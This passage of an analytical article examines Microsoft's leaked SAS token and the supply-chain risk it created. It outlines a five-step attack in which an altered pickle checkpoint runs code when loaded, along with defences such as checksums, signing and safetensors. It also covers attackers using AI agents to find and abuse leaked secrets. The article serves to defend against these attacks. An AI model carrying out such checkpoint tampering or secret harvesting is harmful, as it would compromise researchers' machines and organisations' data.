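Wiz blamed account SAS tokens for the leak, but it also presented the case as an example of two risks in AI development. One is oversharing, in which a research team that handles very large datasets publishes private files along with the ones it meant to release. The other is a supply chain attack, in which someone alters files that people download from a source they trust.

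### Oversharing

Wiz argues that data scientists are rushing to put new AI products into use, and that the amount of data they handle requires extra security checks. It advises security teams to set clear rules for sharing AI datasets outside the company and to work closely with researchers.

The case only partly illustrates the risks of sharing AI data and models. Wiz wrote in its summary that the team was publishing "open-source training data", but the team was sharing trained models, which take up much less space. One of the roughly 70 models is 205 megabytes. Even if they averaged ten times that size, they would total less than half a percent of the 38 terabytes exposed. The most sensitive files were workstation backups, which any office might make.

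The volume of data probably mattered in a less direct way. Moving tens of terabytes is slow, so a team has good reason to keep everything in one account, and nobody can look through that much data before posting a link. But neither company has explained why the backups were in the same account as the models, or whether anyone outside the research team reviewed the link. Microsoft's scanner did find the link, so the security staff had a chance to act without closer contact with the researchers.

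In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies abroad published guidance on AI data security. They recommend sorting data by sensitivity, controlling access accordingly, and using checksums and digital signatures to detect changes. A team that sorted its files by sensitivity would have had a reason to keep employees' backups away from models meant for the public.

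### How an altered model could have run code

The leaked token let anyone overwrite the models, and the repository told visitors to download a model and load it with a script. An attack would have taken five steps:

1. The attacker copies the token from the public link, which gives write access to the account.
2. The attacker replaces a model with an altered file of the same name.
3. A researcher follows the repository's instructions and downloads the altered file from Microsoft's storage. The encrypted connection protects the file on its way but does not show whether someone changed it beforehand.
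4. The researcher's script loads the file.
5. Code hidden in the file runs on the researcher's computer, with access to whatever the researcher can open.

The last step is possible because of pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can make Python find and call a function. This has harmless uses in models. Hugging Face scans pickle files and lists what each one imports. For one file in Polo Club of Data Science's *robust-principles*, another collection of image models, it lists two kinds of storage for numbers, an ordered dictionary and a function that rebuilds arrays.

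An altered file could instead call a function that runs system commands. Python would call it during loading, before the researcher used the model. The attacker would not need a bug in Python, and could leave the model's numbers unchanged so that the model still worked as expected.

Wiz says that the models' file format, `.ckpt`, uses pickle and comes from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The attribution to TensorFlow is almost certainly a mistake. The ending `.ckpt` is short for "checkpoint", and people use it for files from several libraries. Salman and colleagues took their model designs from Torchvision, which is part of PyTorch, a rival library. They also used a research library called Robustness, whose *robustness.model_utils module* describes a function that restores saved checkpoints into PyTorch models.

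Wiz was right about the danger but named the wrong library. PyTorch traditionally saves models with pickle, while TensorFlow's own checkpoints do not use it, so Wiz's argument about pickle would not have applied to them.

Wiz also overstated how far an attack would have spread when it wrote that "every user who trusts Microsoft's GitHub repository would've been infected". Only people who downloaded a model after the attacker changed it, and then loaded it, would have been at risk. There is no public evidence that anyone altered the models, although Microsoft has not said whether it checked them.

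Malicious code has turned up on sites for sharing AI models. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined AI apps, which let people use a model through a web page. It found 27 with backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to take control. Some had been online for more than a year, and at least one spread when another user copied the app. These cases show that people copy shared AI projects without noticing what is in them, although the backdoors were in the apps' code and so are not examples of the pickle attack.

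### What would stop such an attack today

A read-only link, which Azure already offered in 2020, would have prevented the attack at the first step. It would not have helped if someone had stolen the account key or a team member's login, so people who download models also need a way to check them.

A checksum is a value computed from a file's contents that can be used to detect changes to the file, as WinGet does with installers. An attacker with the storage token could have replaced both the models and any checksums kept in the storage account, but could not have altered checksums that the researchers had published in the GitHub repository.

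The models now have checksums, which Hugging Face displays for each large file, as on the page for Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models / resnet18_l2_eps0.01.ckpt*. The history of Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) shows that hadisalman uploaded the models there on 7 July 2023, the day Microsoft replaced the token on GitHub. A matching checksum proves only that a file is the same as the one uploaded that day. If the uploaded copies came from the exposed account and someone had already altered them, the checksums would match the altered files.

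A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. Signatures help only when publishers add them and users check them, and a signed model can still be harmful.

Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, removes the problem with pickle by storing only a model's numbers and a description of their layout, with no instructions to call functions. It does not protect users from malicious scripts supplied with a model or from changes to the numbers themselves, so an attacker could still alter a model to make it misclassify certain pictures.

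Many publishers also continue to use pickle. Madry Lab's files still end in `.ckpt`, and Hugging Face applies its pickle label to *attnResNet-50*, an image model that the user LayerNorm uploaded in 2026.

PyTorch has a restricted "weights only" loader for people who still have to open pickle files, which rejects functions that are not on an approved list. It became available in October 2022, more than two years after the link first appeared, and became the default in January 2025 with version 2.6. Anyone who loaded one of Microsoft's models with the standard settings during the exposure would have lacked this protection.

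The restricted loader does not protect users who turn it off, and they have a reason to when an old file will not load. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a specially made file run code despite the restriction. Version 2.6 had already fixed it, but people with older versions were still exposed.

Microsoft's security researchers have since warned about this kind of attack in *Trained to betray*, which discusses how altered model checkpoints can let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

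### An AI problem or an ordinary leaked credential?

AI work may have made the exposure more likely and more harmful. The team stored a lot of data, wanted outsiders to download its models, and used files that can run code even though they look like plain data. The link was supposed to lead to public models, so it looked less suspicious than a link to private keys would have.

But the mistake could have happened without any of this. Someone published a credential that gave too much access and lasted too long, and the teams behind PC Manager, an ordinary Windows program, did much the same. Leaked credentials were already a familiar problem. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) had searched billions of GitHub files for exposed secrets more than a year before the link appeared. Wiz itself writes in *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* that secrets in public code are "nothing new".

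If AI work makes leaks more likely, AI projects should expose secrets more often than other projects. The largest count for AI comes from Gu and colleagues, who collected 972,546 public apps from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025. They searched the apps' source code and container images (packages that hold an app and the software it needs) with a secret scanner called KeySentinel, and found 3,418 different tokens and keys in 4,846 apps.

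The usual figures for leaked secrets in code in general come from GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's results for 2024, and Briefly's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* summarises those for 2025.

For its *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, Wiz examined the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, except the few with no presence on GitHub. Its researchers searched old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal repositories for secrets, and counted only those they had verified.

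| Source | What was searched | Share with at least one secret |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Public AI apps, 2024–2025 | 0.5% |
| GitGuardian, cited by Kenney and colleagues | 69.6 million public GitHub repositories, 2024 | 4.61% |
| GitGuardian, cited by Briefly | Public repositories, 2025 | 5.6% |
| GitGuardian, cited by Briefly | Companies' internal repositories, 2025 | 32.2% |
| Wiz | Leading private AI companies on GitHub | 65% |

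The rate for AI apps is about a tenth of the rate for public repositories, but the gap is not a reliable measure of how careful AI developers are, because the scanners differ and count different things as secrets. Hugging Face also scans for secrets itself, which may have led some developers to remove theirs before the study. Kenney and colleagues warn that GitGuardian's figure is a vendor's measurement, "not a census", and that finding a credential does not prove it still worked. Gu and colleagues do not report how many of their 3,418 tokens worked.

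Automatic counts can also be too high. In a separate test, Gu and colleagues looked for apps that wrote secrets into their activity logs, which anyone could read on Hugging Face. Their software flagged 936 apps. When they checked 500 of them by hand, they confirmed a leak in only 94, so the true total may be closer to 180.

Wiz's 65% is a share of companies, and a company may have many repositories, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures. If every repository had an independent 5.6% chance of containing a secret, a company with 18 of them would have about a 65% chance of at least one leak. Wiz did not survey similar companies outside AI, so its figure cannot show whether AI companies are more likely to leak secrets. Wiz also found that the types of secret were similar to those in its earlier, broader search.

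The survey is better evidence of how much damage a leak at an AI company can do. One company's token, left in a deleted copy of a repository, gave access to about 1,000 private models. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn companies failed to reach them or got no reply. Microsoft's response within two days was good by comparison.

Gu and colleagues also found that sharing AI projects can spread a leak. The container image of an official Replicate app included an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account, and the same token was in the images of 76 other apps. Developers often build on someone else's image, so one mistake can be copied many times without anyone seeing it in their own code.

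More recent figures suggest AI is changing which secrets leak. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, according to Briefly. They made up about 4% of the 28.6 million new secrets in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). AI-assisted code changes also leak secrets at twice the usual rate, according to the report.

New secrets rose by 34% that year, but public code changes rose by 43%, according to GitGuardian (2026). Secrets per change therefore fell by about 6%. AI may be increasing leaks mainly by helping people produce more code. These figures cannot explain a link posted in July 2020, before AI coding assistants were in common use.

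An ordinary leaked credential explains the exposure of Microsoft's files better than anything specific to AI does. The AI side of the case matters more for the potential harm, because write access to model files could have put the people who downloaded them at risk.

### AI agents that search for secrets

Even if only Wiz used Microsoft's link, someone who leaves a similar link on GitHub now has less reason to expect the same luck.

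On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers searching GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which programs use to sign in to other services. The attackers searched with ARTEX, a system of AI agents made for testing computer defences. The attackers' agents then used the secrets to get into organisations and carry out further actions there.

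Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that, from 28 October, Microsoft saw sign-ins to several organisations from a single internet address, using stolen credentials that still worked. In one case the attackers took data from Azure storage accounts and from Key Vaults, where Azure customers keep passwords and keys. They also misused the victim's Azure AI services.

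Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that now use the tool, including Salt Typhoon, which Microsoft links to China. It says they use ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks and attacking credentials. Other criminals had already used AI tools for this purpose. Microsoft describes malware called s1ngularity that took over AI tools on victims' computers to search for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims.

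Microsoft's account of the GitHub searches concerns OAuth secrets, and no one has published a count of the SAS links that agents have found. But a leaked SAS link is easier to use than an OAuth secret, because an attacker does not have to sign in or work out where the credential belongs.

The 2019 study shows that automatic searches of GitHub are older than AI agents. Agents probably make more difference after a secret has been found. In 2021, a person who came across Microsoft's link would have had to explore 38 terabytes, recognise the backups, find the passwords and try them. Agents can do much of that work without a person watching, and for many links at once, so the amount of data in an account offers less protection than it did.

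Leaked credentials remain useful to attackers because owners often fail to revoke them. GitGuardian retested a set of credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. The token in Microsoft's repository was valid until 2051 and could easily have kept working as long as those credentials if Wiz had not reported it.

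Honest researchers follow Microsoft's rule against testing other people's tokens, but an attacker's agent can ignore it and start downloading at once. Organisations that have published files through SAS links therefore need to search their own old repositories, including earlier versions of files, and cancel any token that gives more access than they intended.
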